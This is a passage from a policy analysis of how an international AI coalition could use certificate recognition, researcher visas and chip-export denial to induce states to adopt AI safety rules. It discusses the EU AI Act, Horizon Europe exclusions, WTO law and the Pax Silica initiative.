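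This provision gives the EU a little to withhold, but not much. A developer from a country without an agreement can hire a European body instead. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, developers can also carry out the assessment themselves, with biometric systems the main exception. The general-purpose models behind chatbots don't need a certificate, since the Commission supervises their developers directly.

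The EU also isn't ready to certify much yet. When the European Commission (2025) proposed amending the Act, it cited delays in designating assessment bodies and a lack of harmonized standards (the official European standards for meeting the Act's requirements). The European Parliament approved the amendments on June 16, 2026, in a form already agreed with the other EU institutions (Council of the European Union, 2026). The amendments postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review. Until then, a government has little reason to accept costly obligations in return for the right to issue European AI certificates.

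Companies can already get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023. Auditors check whether a company has assigned responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and keeps improving its procedures. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, so a certified company can still release a dangerous model. Certification is also voluntary, and it is valuable mostly because customers ask for it. A coalition would have to write such certificates into its members' laws before it could use them as a reward.

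Other recent agreements concern standards more than certificates. In July 2026 the Canadian and Korean AI safety institutes agreed to support interoperable standards for evaluating frontier models. *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026), which announced the agreement, doesn't mention mutual recognition of certificates. In November, Canada, France, several other governments, and companies including Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris Call. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the signatories will develop and follow common technical standards, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta haven't signed.

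The Paris Call isn't binding. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes one of the call's plans, a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format that would help people compare models. Anyone could read it, including governments that didn't join.

The EU and Korea are closer to real recognition, but for electronics. They agreed in April 2026 to work toward recognition, according to The Brussels Times' *Digital trade and supply chain deal boosts EU–South Korea alliance*. They have negotiated a separate digital trade agreement that covers software and cloud computing, and a European Parliament committee backed it on December 1.

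### What trade law allows

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade limits how a coalition could use recognition. Governments may set their own level of safety and demand proof, but they may not use rules or tests to discriminate between countries. They should also accept foreign test results where possible, if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure is as reliable as their own. The European Commission's *Recital 127* page links the AI Act's rule on foreign bodies to these commitments and calls for the Commission to pursue recognition agreements. The EU still requires an agreement first, so it evidently doesn't think the commitments oblige it to recognize everyone.

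A coalition could refuse a country's certificates because the country's laboratories are careless or because it doesn't let inspectors in. Refusing them because its government won't limit the training of large models would be harder to defend, since that policy has no bearing on whether a laboratory tested a medical scanner properly. This is a serious obstacle to issue linkage, which here would mean recognizing certificates only from countries that limit training.

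Barring outsiders from using members' laboratories would make denial more effective but would look more like discrimination. Some proposals go further and make the certification of a whole country a condition of trade. Governments might defend such measures on national security grounds. They may also have more freedom with hosted models, because the agreement covers goods, and a model used over the internet is probably a service.

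### No settled test for frontier models

Mutual recognition of safety certificates for frontier models is difficult because governments haven't agreed on what such a certificate should mean. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a catalogue entry for a 2024 European technical report, lists gaps in existing certification schemes and problems with measurement.

The result of even a simple test can depend heavily on how many times it is run. Suppose one country certifies any model that fails to carry out a simulated cyberattack ten times in a row. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of twenty would pass about 60% of the time. If another country requires fifty failures in a row, the same model would pass only about 8% of the time. The second country would be unwise to accept the first one's certificate, even if both laboratories were competent and honest.

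Certificates for AI would go out of date quickly. Common Criteria certificates normally stay on the list of certified products for five years, but a developer may replace a frontier model within months. New attacks can also defeat safeguards that passed every test when the model came out. A coalition would need short-lived certificates, a new test after each important change, and laboratories able to keep up with the testing.

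Governments could start more modestly by following the chemical arrangement, whose members must accept one another's test data but decide for themselves whether to allow each chemical. They could agree to accept test results from inspected AI laboratories, with full records of how the testers ran each test, and then apply their own limits. They would still need common methods to make the results comparable. Those methods would soon be available to outsiders too, so the coalition could withhold only its acceptance of results from outsiders' laboratories.

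## Researcher mobility and visas

A visa, like a certificate, is valuable only because a foreign government accepts it. States have wide legal power to refuse foreigners entry or permission to work, and they can enforce a refusal at the border or through employers. In terms of legal power and enforcement, access to a country's laboratories is among the easiest AI benefits to withhold.

Work visas are an awkward benefit for a coalition to offer, though. A certificate helps a country's companies at home, but a researcher has to leave the country to use a work visa. A government that accepts a coalition's obligations in return for visas may therefore lose some of its best people.

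Suppose a researcher's absence costs her country 3 a year. If she returns after three years, her new skills make her work worth an extra 2 a year for the next ten. Over the thirteen years, her country gains 11 if she returns and loses 39 if she never does. It comes out ahead only if more than 78% of those who leave come back. (The example omits money that emigrants send home, and students who choose the subject because it might take them abroad.)

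### Four kinds of access

Governments can open their research to foreigners in several ways, which benefit different people.

| | Researcher | Sending state | Receiving state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work visa | Gains pay and better equipment | Loses, unless most people return | Gains a skilled worker |
| Short exchange | Gains skills and contacts | Usually gains, because the visitor goes home | Gains ideas, but reveals some of its own |
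| Eligibility for joint research funds | Gains grants and partners | Gains, because the work can stay at home | Gains partners, but faces more competition for grants |
| Permission to work on controlled technology | Gains access to more jobs | Gains only if the researcher returns or works from home | Gains labor, but risks losing secrets |

Joint research funds reward a state best, since a scientist in Zurich can win a European grant and spend it there. Short exchanges also work reasonably well, but a few months in a foreign laboratory is a small reward for demanding obligations.

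Work visas can still be part of a bargain between governments. Australians have had their own American work visa since 2005, after the two countries made a trade agreement, and Canadians can work in the United States in many professions under the North American trade agreement. But those agreements cover far more than visas, so they don't show that a government would agree to much in return for visas alone.

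### Switzerland and Britain outside Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe, the EU's research program for 2021 to 2027, is the nearest thing to an experiment in excluding states from research. Researchers from associated countries compete for its grants on nearly equal terms with those in the EU. The EU withheld association from Switzerland for four years and from Britain for three because of disputes unrelated to research.

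The dispute with Switzerland was over a general treaty under which the country would have adopted changes in EU market rules and accepted a new way of settling disagreements. The Swiss government rejected the treaty on May 26, 2021. About a month later, the European Commission announced that it would treat Switzerland as a non-associated country, according to Swissinfo's *Why is Horizon Europe important for Switzerland and the European Union?*. The dispute with Britain was over the Northern Ireland protocol, the part of the Brexit settlement that kept Northern Ireland under EU rules for goods.

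Researchers in both countries could still join many projects but lost the leading positions. Universities UK's *Realising our potential* (2026) says British organizations couldn't lead research consortia or hold grants from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual scientists. Times Higher Education's *UK astronomers fear bit-part role in European space mission* describes an astronomer who handed his project to a colleague in Amsterdam. He was more worried about losing influence over plans for a new space telescope than about losing the grant.

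The UK government's *Statistics on UK Participation in EU Framework Programmes, 2014-2024* gives Britain's share of the money awarded:

| | Peak | 2023 | 2024, after return |
|---|---|---|---|
| All funding | 16.0% (2015) | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Excellent Science, mainly grants to individuals | 21.2% (2014) | 11.0% | 14.3% |
| Global Challenges, mainly large consortia | 13.4% (2015) | 3.7% | 6.2% |

Exclusion can't explain the whole decline. Roughly two-thirds of the fall from 16.0% to 5.8% came before the exclusion began, and the 2024 share was about the same as in 2020, at the end of the previous program, when Britain still had full access. The figures for 2021 to 2023 count winning proposals rather than signed grants, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

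British participation in EU research programmes fell mostly because researchers applied less often. Chemistry World's *Brexit led to decline in UK participation in EU research programmes* reports that the country fell from first to fifth place in submitting proposals between 2014 and 2020, while its success rate held up. The success rate peaked at 19.6% in 2022, during the exclusion. After the 2016 referendum, researchers may have avoided partnerships they thought politics could break up. If so, the prospect of exclusion caused much of the harm before any official had refused a grant.

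Britain's collaborative grants have also recovered more slowly than its individual ones. *UK at 60-70% of past performance in Horizon collaborations, says Russell Group* (Science|Business, July 2025) reported that Britain was winning only 60 to 70% of the collaborative grants it used to win. A scientist can apply for an individual grant as soon as the rules allow, but a collaborative bid needs partners, who may have found someone else in the meantime.

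### Replacing the money

Both governments paid their own researchers instead. Britain guaranteed funding for successful applicants and, in 2023, published plans for a £14.6 billion national alternative called Pioneer. Switzerland provided CHF 2,651 million for the four years of calls, according to *Participation of Switzerland in EU programmes and initiatives for research and innovation* (2025), a summary by the Swiss research ministry (SERI). Of that total, CHF 1,822 million paid for Swiss places in European projects, and CHF 829 million funded replacements for the parts of the program that were closed to Swiss researchers.

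A state outside a research fund doesn't have to pay into it, so it can use that money to replace the grants. Suppose a state pays in 10 a year and wins grants worth 10, and the foreign partners and prestige that come with them are worth another 2. If it is shut out, it can give the 10 to its researchers directly, so it loses at most 2.

The partners were harder to replace. SERI counts 2,269 Swiss project participations in the calls from 2021 to 2024, so exclusion was far from complete. But ACA, a Brussels association that promotes academic cooperation, describes an analysis by the technical university EPFL, which found that invitations to join European projects had fallen and the first start-ups were moving away. The EU also excluded Swiss researchers from some work it considered strategic, particularly in quantum technology.

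Research Professional News' *European Research Council data reveal 337 terminated grants to UK winners* counts 337 British winners whose ERC grants ended and 41 who left the country. About one in nine of these 378 emigrated, even though Britain had offered them replacement funding. EU countries gained a little from this exclusion, but their researchers also lost British and Swiss partners.

### Whether the EU got what it wanted

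The EU had its clearest success in an earlier dispute with Switzerland. After Swiss voters backed limits on immigration in February 2014, their government declined to extend free movement to Croatia, which had recently joined the EU. The EU reduced Switzerland to partial association with its research program at the time, and made full association from 2017 conditional on Switzerland extending free movement to Croatia. Switzerland ratified the extension in December 2016.

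In the later dispute, Swiss negotiators agreed in December 2024 to a new package of treaties that revised the market rules and dispute procedure their government had rejected. Switzerland then rejoined Horizon Europe, effective January 1, 2025, at a cost of around CHF 600 million, and Swiss researchers could lead projects again. By restoring access before the Swiss parliament or voters had approved the package, the EU gave up some of its leverage.

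Britain and the EU settled their dispute in February 2023 with the Windsor Framework. Britain dropped a bill that would have overridden the protocol, and the EU accepted fewer checks on goods that stay in Northern Ireland. Britain joined Horizon Europe on January 1, 2024. LSE's *What associated country status means for UK social sciences and humanities researchers* (2024) explains that Britain must pay more if its grants exceed its contribution by over 8% two years in a row. The terms are meant to stop Britain from making a lasting profit from the program, so its main gain is the chance to collaborate and compete with other Europeans.

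So the EU got one specific concession, one promise and one compromise. Research was only part of the pressure in each case, and probably a minor part, since trade was worth much more. In May 2021, for example, the EU stopped recognizing new Swiss medical device certificates. The episodes are decent evidence that governments want to be in a research club, but weak evidence that exclusion from one can change a costly policy by itself.

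### Where AI researchers train and stay

AI talent flows mostly toward the United States. The Paulson Institute, an American research organization that tracks the field's leading authors, estimated in 2020 that nearly a third of the world's top AI researchers were Chinese. Most of them worked for American companies and universities, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a later estimate that 38% of the top AI researchers at American organizations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities.

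Few of the Chinese AI researchers working in the United States have left. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, revisited 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been working there in 2019. In 2025, 87 were still doing research at American universities or companies, according to Ben's Bites' *CEIP study*. An older study, described in CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*, found that nine in ten Chinese students who finished AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years. In the example above, the sending state needed 78% of its researchers to return. No more than about 13% of the 2019 group did, so on these numbers China loses heavily from American visas.

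But high retention can hide a fall in arrivals. A group that loses 13% of its researchers in six years loses about 2.3% a year, and at that rate it would take thirty years to shrink by half even if no newcomers joined. The American lead had already narrowed by 2022. MIT Technology Review (2024) reports that the share of elite AI researchers working in the United States fell from almost three-fifths in 2019 to two-fifths in 2022. This may be partly because China now trains more researchers and offers them better jobs.

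### Visa policies in late 2026

American companies hire many foreign researchers on the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on certain new petitions, mostly for people outside the country. A federal court in Massachusetts struck down the agencies' implementation of the fee in June 2026. That September, Trump extended the fee until September 21, 2027, and a California judge later blocked the extended version too. Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee* reports that officials have begun approving petitions without payment while the government appeals. The Legal 500's *Nora Katz Outlines H-1B Fee Considerations For Healthcare Employers* (2026) confirms that officials still couldn't collect the fee as of November 19.

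The White House says that employers paid the $100,000 H-1B visa fee for just over 700 petitions in its first year. Requests to process H-1B workers through consulates abroad fell by nearly 97% over two application seasons, according to Hindustan Times' *$100,000 H-1B visa fee extended by another year* (2026). These figures cover all occupations, and outsourcing companies account for much of the decline in applications. A new selection system that favors higher wages also affected who applied.

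The fee comes to about $33,000 a year over an initial three-year visa. An AI company that pays a researcher $1 million a year could easily afford that, and it might be able to avoid the fee by using the O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability. For a university that pays a junior researcher $70,000 a year, the fee would equal almost half the salary. It would therefore probably keep out few leading researchers but many young scientists who might become leading researchers later.

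Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026) describes a separate proposal for a $103,265 fee, which would also apply to foreign graduates already in the United States. On November 16, a judge set aside a rule that would have generally limited foreign students and exchange visitors to stays of four years, according to The National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods*. The next day, another judge suspended limits on internships for foreign students, according to Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026).

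The H-1B fee depends little on foreign governments' AI policies. An employer would owe the same $100,000 for a researcher from Britain as for one from Russia, so Britain couldn't get its scientists an exemption by accepting limits on AI.

China is trying both to attract foreign researchers and to keep its own. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa for young science and technology graduates, who don't need a Chinese employer to apply. In 2026 it began requiring leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before traveling abroad. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), based on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that some executives' spouses and children now need approval too, even for short trips. Since September 15, China has also been able to bar people from leaving if it considers them a danger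 to "industrial or technological security" (quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

A government that stops its researchers from leaving evidently sees their departure as a loss, so offering it more work visas for them would make little sense as a reward. The researchers might not be allowed to use the visas either.

America's allies have been recruiting as well. In 2025 Britain announced a £54 million Global Talent Fund, the EU promised €500 million over three years under the slogan "Choose Europe", and Canada set aside C$1.7 billion to bring in more than 1,000 researchers. These programs compete with one another, and all are meant to attract scientists from the United States. Members of a coalition of these countries would therefore be taking researchers from each other, and the smaller ones might want a limit on recruitment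 before more visas.

### Letting someone in but not letting them do the work

American deemed-export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, so the government can deny someone particular work without denying them entry. Whether the employer needs a license normally depends on the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. An employer applying for an H-1B visa must state whether the job will require an export license for the worker.

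For example, a British and a Chinese engineer might have the same visa and work for the same chip company. If the company's manufacturing process requires a license for China but not for Britain, the British engineer can read the files describing it immediately, while the Chinese engineer has to wait for a license or work on something else. Permanent residents of the United States don't need a license, and the rules generally exempt published information and basic research that scientists intend to publish.

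These exemptions leave much of AI research uncontrolled. A foreign employee can freely read a published paper on training methods, and many unpublished methods aren't on the control list. But the government can add controls quickly. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models covered the company's own foreign employees, whatever their visas allowed.

A coalition could use this system to reward member states by lifting the license requirement for their citizens. The United States did something similar in 2024, when it removed many export-license requirements for Australia and Britain, its partners in the AUKUS defense pact. A member would gain even if none of its researchers emigrated, because its laboratories could join sensitive projects. The other members would have to trust its security, much as they must trust its testing laboratories before accepting its certificates.

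### Protecting secrets and losing talent

The case for restricting mobility is that researchers carry secrets, including know-how that nobody has written down. In 2024, for example, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google, with copying more than 500 confidential files about its AI computing systems while he secretly worked with Chinese companies. Refusing him a visa would have prevented this, but tighter control over the files might have too, with much smaller drawbacks.

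Sheehan and Zhuang's figures give a rough idea of that cost. If the United States had excluded all 100 researchers, it would have lost the 87 who stayed in order to stop at most 13 from taking their knowledge elsewhere. That would make sense only if each leaver did at least 6.7 times as much harm as each stayer did good. The harm might be that large for someone with access to unreleased model weights or a chip factory's processes, but it is hard to believe of the average researcher. (People who stay can also leak secrets, which makes the comparison somewhat too favorable to open borders.)

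Restrictions can also send talent to a rival. Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950, American officials accused him of being a communist and took away his security clearance. They then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, before letting him leave for China, where he led the missile program. This is only one case from the 1950s, but it shows why shutting out a talented person can be worse than a leak, since the rival gets his future work as well as the secrets he already knows.

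China's exit limits keep its current experts at home, but The Business Times notes that ambitious engineers may decide to leave earlier in their careers, before they are important enough to restrict. Those already abroad have a new reason not to return. China might not notice the loss for years, because the engineers who leave early would still be students.

The evidence that receiving states gain from foreign talent is stronger than the evidence that excluding it protects secrets, partly because there is nothing to measure when a secret stays safe. For most research, these states therefore seem to lose more than they protect by excluding foreign researchers. Where a secret is valuable, requiring a license for the work that involves it protects the secret and leaves the researcher free to do everything else.

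A coalition could use work visas to encourage states to join. Members could make it easy for researchers from nonmember states to move to them, and agree to recruit less aggressively from one another. A state that stayed out would then risk losing its scientists, and members would gain by admitting them, as they gain by imposing Nordhaus's tariff on nonmembers. But the policy would work badly against a state that restricts exit, and members would have to admit researchers from the countries they trust least.

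## Denying AI inputs as the penalty on nonmembers

Nordhaus's climate club penalizes outsiders by taxing what they sell. Under several proposals for AI, members would instead refuse to sell outsiders what they need to build and run advanced models. A state could not buy advanced chips or rent large amounts of compute until it accepted the coalition's rules.

### What each design would withhold

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023), one of the earliest proposals, calls for an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries rather than companies or models. A country would earn its certificate by regulating its AI industry to an international standard. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialized hardware to those countries. Both bans could be conditions of certification,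 so a member that broke them would risk losing its own certificate. This should make members more likely to enforce the bans.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition whose members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and stopping nonmembers from undermining the first two commitments. The proposal would extend existing chip controls to large amounts of cloud compute and to the weights of high-risk models. The coalition could expel a member that broke the rules and so cut it off from frontier hardware and software. The name refers to Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and the proposal compares the role of chips to that of enriched uranium in nuclear agreements.

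*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) follows the nuclear model even more closely. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and a Secure Chips Agreement would bar uncertified countries from importing advanced chips. The agreement would start with a registry that gives every chip a number and add random audits later. Belfield argues that chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear equipment, because many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59.

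Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposes that a coalition of democracies keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries and use its lead in AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would then offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy.

| Design | What members withhold | From whom | What a state must do to get it |
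|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Markets for goods made with AI; AI hardware | Uncertified countries | Regulate AI to an international standard |
| O'Keefe | Chips, cloud compute, weights of high-risk models | States outside the agreement or expelled from it | Regulate frontier AI and help enforce the controls |
| Belfield | Advanced chips | Countries without certified regulation | Satisfy the agency's inspectors |
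| Amodei | Chips and chip-making equipment; the benefits of advanced AI | Adversaries; states that don't support the coalition | Support the democracies' strategy |

Under the first three designs, states get access in exchange for adopting safety rules, but under Amodei's they get it in exchange for political support, so a state could accept the offer without regulating any models.

### How much denial the penalty needs

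In the ten-state example, a state that joins gives up 10, gets 3 back from its own effort and keeps a benefit worth 8. It joins only if 3 + p·e·8 is at least 10, so p·e has to be at least seven-eighths. The less certain members are to act, the more complete their denial has to be:

| Chance that members carry out the denial (p) | Effective denial needed (e) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 87.5% |
| 95% | 92.1% |
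| 90% | 97.2% |
| Below 87.5% | Impossible |

This is why the state stayed out earlier when p and e were both 90%, even though the coalition usually kept its word and only a tenth of the benefit reached nonmembers.

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured what access to chips is worth to a government or what a serious safety law would cost it. If w were 20 instead of 8, the coalition would need to deny only 35% of it. But shortfalls in p and e compound whatever the numbers are, and the evidence on chips gives little reason to expect a high e. In the earlier example of smuggling and homemade chips, the outsider fell 76% short of the computing power it wanted, so even with p at 100%, w would have to be 9.2. Once members also licensed half a million older chips for sale, w would have to be 27.

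A coalition with a weak penalty can ask for less. If it required 8% less effort from every member, joining would cost a state 9.2, the state would gain 2.8 from its own effort, and a penalty of 6.5 would be just enough to make joining worthwhile. Nordhaus found a similar pattern with carbon prices, where every region joined when the target was modest but few did when it was ambitious. An AI coalition might therefore start by requiring incident reports and pre-release tests, and leave limits on training for later.

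### Paying states to join

The coalition could also offer rewards. O'Keefe lists subsidized access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. He sees these as compensation for the burden of regulation, and wants the states that would receive them to help write the terms. Belfield's proposed agency would similarly promote research and share benefits, as well as carry out inspections.

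Even a small reward can matter. When p and e are both 90%, the state in the example is short by only about 0.5, so a payment of 1 a year would bring it in. Cash is also perfectly excludable, because outsiders can't copy or smuggle a payment the coalition never made.

Rewards cost the most when every state joins. Members then never have to carry out a penalty, but they have to pay the reward to everyone, every year. Suppose three rich members pay 1 to each of the other seven. Each of the three pays about 2.3 a year and gets 21 in return from the seven states' contributions, so as a group they should be glad to pay. But each would still prefer that the other two pay, so the free-rider problem recurs among the three.

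O'Keefe also warns that a state might leave after receiving the benefits and keep them. Hosted models and rented compute avoid this risk, but they leave the recipient dependent. Some governments in the Global South already think that the nuclear agreements promised more than they delivered, and China offers technology with fewer conditions. A coalition that offers only benefits it can withdraw may therefore have to offer a lot of them.

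### Where denial differs from a tariff

Nordhaus's tariff pays the countries that impose it, while a ban on exports loses them sales. One reply is that chip makers lose little during a shortage, when another buyer is waiting. A coalition could also tax exports to outsiders instead of banning them. In the earlier example, permission to buy $1.25 billion worth of chips was worth $375 million to a country. If the buyer bears the whole of a 25% tax, it pays an extra $312.5 million. It loses 83% of what a ban would take from it, and the members collect money. (The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the 25% charge on H200s bound for China takes the form of a tariff when they enter the United States.)

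A nonmember that pays a tax on chips still gets the chips, so the tax can put pressure on it but won't stop it from training a dangerous model. A coalition has to decide whether it wants to pressure nonmembers or prevent that training, because the best penalty for one purpose can defeat the other.

Denial weakens over time as outsiders find substitutes. A tariff doesn't weaken this way, because an exporter can't easily replace the European market. If p is 95%, and e starts at 95% and falls by five points a year, the penalty is large enough in the first year but too small in the second. However, the value of the withheld good, w, may be growing. If it rises by 10% a year, the penalty keeps growing for eight years, until effective denial has fallen to 55%. The outcome therefore depends on whether frontier AI gains value faster than outsiders find replacements. The open-weight lag of only a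 few months suggests that they find replacements quickly, at least for models.

A tariff hurts any country that exports, whereas a refusal to sell chips hurts only countries that want a lot of chips. Suppose three of the ten states value access at 20 each, three at 8 and four at 2. If every state valued access at the average of 9.2, that would be enough for all of them to join at p = e = 0.9, but with these values only the first three join. This matters less than it seems to, because a state with no interest in frontier AI is unlikely to train a dangerous model. It could still host data centers for somebody who would, but the threat of losing its chips would then be strong.

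Supply is where the designs depend most on particular facts. If three countries sold equally good chips and each was 95% likely to refuse an outsider, all three would refuse only 86% of the time, and the penalty would fail even without leakage. Today's advanced chips, however, come from a chain in which American designers, Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories all have a part. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the supply chain's value. When the links depend on one another, one refusal is enough. If three links each refuse only 70% of the time, independently of each other, at least one refuses 97% of the time. With e at 90%, that just reaches seven-eighths. (A Dutch refusal would take effect slowly, because the factories already have many of the machines they need.)

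The chip supply chain also exposes the sellers to this penalty. Members can't punish a state by withholding what it makes itself, so a country that made complete chips alone could leave without fear of being cut off, but no country makes frontier chips alone. The dependence is still unequal. American rules can stop a Dutch or Taiwanese sale, and it is hard to picture the Netherlands expelling the United States for neglecting its safety rules.

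The most serious objection concerns China. A climate club gains a great deal by including China, but O'Keefe and Belfield both build on the existing chip controls, which mainly target it. If China stays outside, the members' safety rules don't apply to one of the two leading AI industries. China can also sell or give substitutes to every other outsider, which lowers e for all of them. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) warned that cheaper, "good enough" Chinese systems might become the default in much of the world.

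Supporters can answer that denial at least slows China down, and that the coalition can invite China later. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should be members, and Belfield's plan for a joint AI project by the United States and its allies ends with agreements with adversaries. Inviting China later is risky because by then it may have built its own supply, and the coalition may have little left to offer.

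### Export denial in trade law

The main WTO agreement on goods, the GATT, generally forbids its members to restrict exports except through duties, taxes or other charges. An export tax would therefore be easier to defend than a ban. In 1988 a panel applied this rule to semiconductors and ruled against Japan for pressing its chip makers not to sell abroad below cost. In 2014 the United States, the EU and Japan won a case against Chinese limits on rare earth exports. If they denied chips to outsiders, they would have to defend a similar kind of restriction.

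Their defense would be the security exception, which allows a government to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including trade in goods meant to supply a military, and war or another emergency in international relations. The United States holds that each government judges for itself whether those circumstances exist. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held instead that panels may check. In 2022, other panels rejected the American claim that security justified tariffs on steel and aluminum. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear new cases since December 2019, so the rulings were left without legal force.

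The exception fits controls on chips for the Chinese military fairly well. It fits much worse if a coalition refuses to sell chips to Brazil only because Brazil lacks a safety law. In that case, the coalition might do better with a separate exception for measures that protect human life or health. A WTO case about shrimp is a useful precedent. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it hadn't certified as protecting sea turtles. WTO judges ruled against the ban in 1998 because it demanded nearly identical rules everywhere and treated countries unequally. In 2001 they accepted a revised version that certified any country whose protection was comparably effective.

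This is close to what Trager and colleagues propose. The shrimp case involved imports and a different exception, for natural resources, so it doesn't settle what would happen with chip exports. But it suggests that a coalition should judge each country by how well its rules work and offer everyone the same terms. Amodei's design would have trouble passing that test because it sorts countries by their politics.

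Legal risk may not deter governments. China opened a WTO case against the American chip controls in December 2022, but the controls continued. Retaliation is a more immediate danger, because China has used its near-monopolies in critical minerals as a weapon in the recent tariff war.

### Pax Silica

The largest actual coalition on AI inputs is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025. It is meant to secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and AI systems, and to reduce dependence on China. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that some people called it a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

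Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, is much milder. Governments say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to every layer of AI technology. They also say they will cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology and act against dumping and other unfair trade practices. The text calls trustworthy AI systems essential to security, but it doesn't require a government to test or regulate any. It sets no penalty for staying out and no procedure for expelling a member. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, gave few details when journalists asked what signatories had to do. CEPA, a Washington think tank, found the criteria for taking part unclear.

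Membership counts differ. Kertai's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) names seven signatories at the launch, while the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* gives eleven. At a summit on June 25, 2026, nine more joined according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), or ten according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). They included the European Union, for which the European Commission signed. There were 25 members by August and still 25 on October 22.

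The benefits are modest so far. Members get access to shared investment opportunities, and in March 2026 the State Department announced a $250 million fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the money Congress had provided or the department had spent. Split evenly among 25 signatories, the fund would come to $10 million each, less than 3% of what permission to buy 50,000 chips was worth to one country in the earlier example. Another project, worth up to $50 million and starting in Panama, would speed qualifying cargo through customs. Faster clearance is excludable, but public records through mid-November did not show that the department had named anyone to build the system.

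At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. According to MLex, it commits them to favor growth over strict regulation of AI. A state that signed it to please Washington would be promising roughly the opposite of what O'Keefe and Belfield ask for.

### Kazakhstan's double membership

Kazakhstan signed the declaration in June. Three weeks later, on July 16, it was one of 29 governments to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* reported in October that it was still the only state in both.

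In August, Reuters' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* described a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries. The draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and warned that they could not combine Pax Silica with initiatives whose expectations conflicted with it. An American official said that countries joining China's organization would be excluded. Reuters couldn't determine when the letter would be sent or whether it would change first. According to The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), by October the department was saying openly that a country could not be a trusted partner while taking a substantial part in a competing initiative.

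Under the letter, members would have to give up more without gaining any added benefit. Signing a nonbinding text commits a government to almost nothing, so 25 governments could sign in return for small rewards. Giving up China's organization is a larger sacrifice, at least for states that hope for Chinese investment. Indonesia has joined the Chinese body and wants to take part in both groups, and Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, has said it is considering the same.

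Kazakhstan should be easy to pressure because it would have no equally good supplier if Washington refused to license exports of Nvidia chips. Its two national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and the first arrived late because the country had to wait for an American export license. Its government plans a data center complex with 100,000 Nvidia chips, more than the United States authorized for the Emirati and Saudi companies combined in 2025.

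Yet Kazakhstan was still in both groups more than two months after the draft letter became public, and on October 2 companies signed an initial agreement to build one of the data centers. The United States wants Kazakhstan's minerals, and Nvidia wants the sale. Similarly, in the Kyoto model, the others would not exclude the United States from joint research, because they would lose its contribution. American officials can still refuse a license until the last chip has shipped, but so far the case is evidence that p is low when the outsider has something to sell.

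### The November declaration

On November 15, 2026, ten of the participants signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. They were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) said Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

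According to the declaration, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories want to protect technology that would give "hostile actors" a military, intelligence or economic advantage, as well as the ports, networks and power supplies on which AI supply chains depend. The definition of sensitive technology also mentions misuse that could threaten economic or national security, which is the closest the declaration comes to addressing AI safety. Five proposed working groups, including one on security and resilience, would put the declaration into practice. It does not require any signatory to inspect a developer or delay a model.

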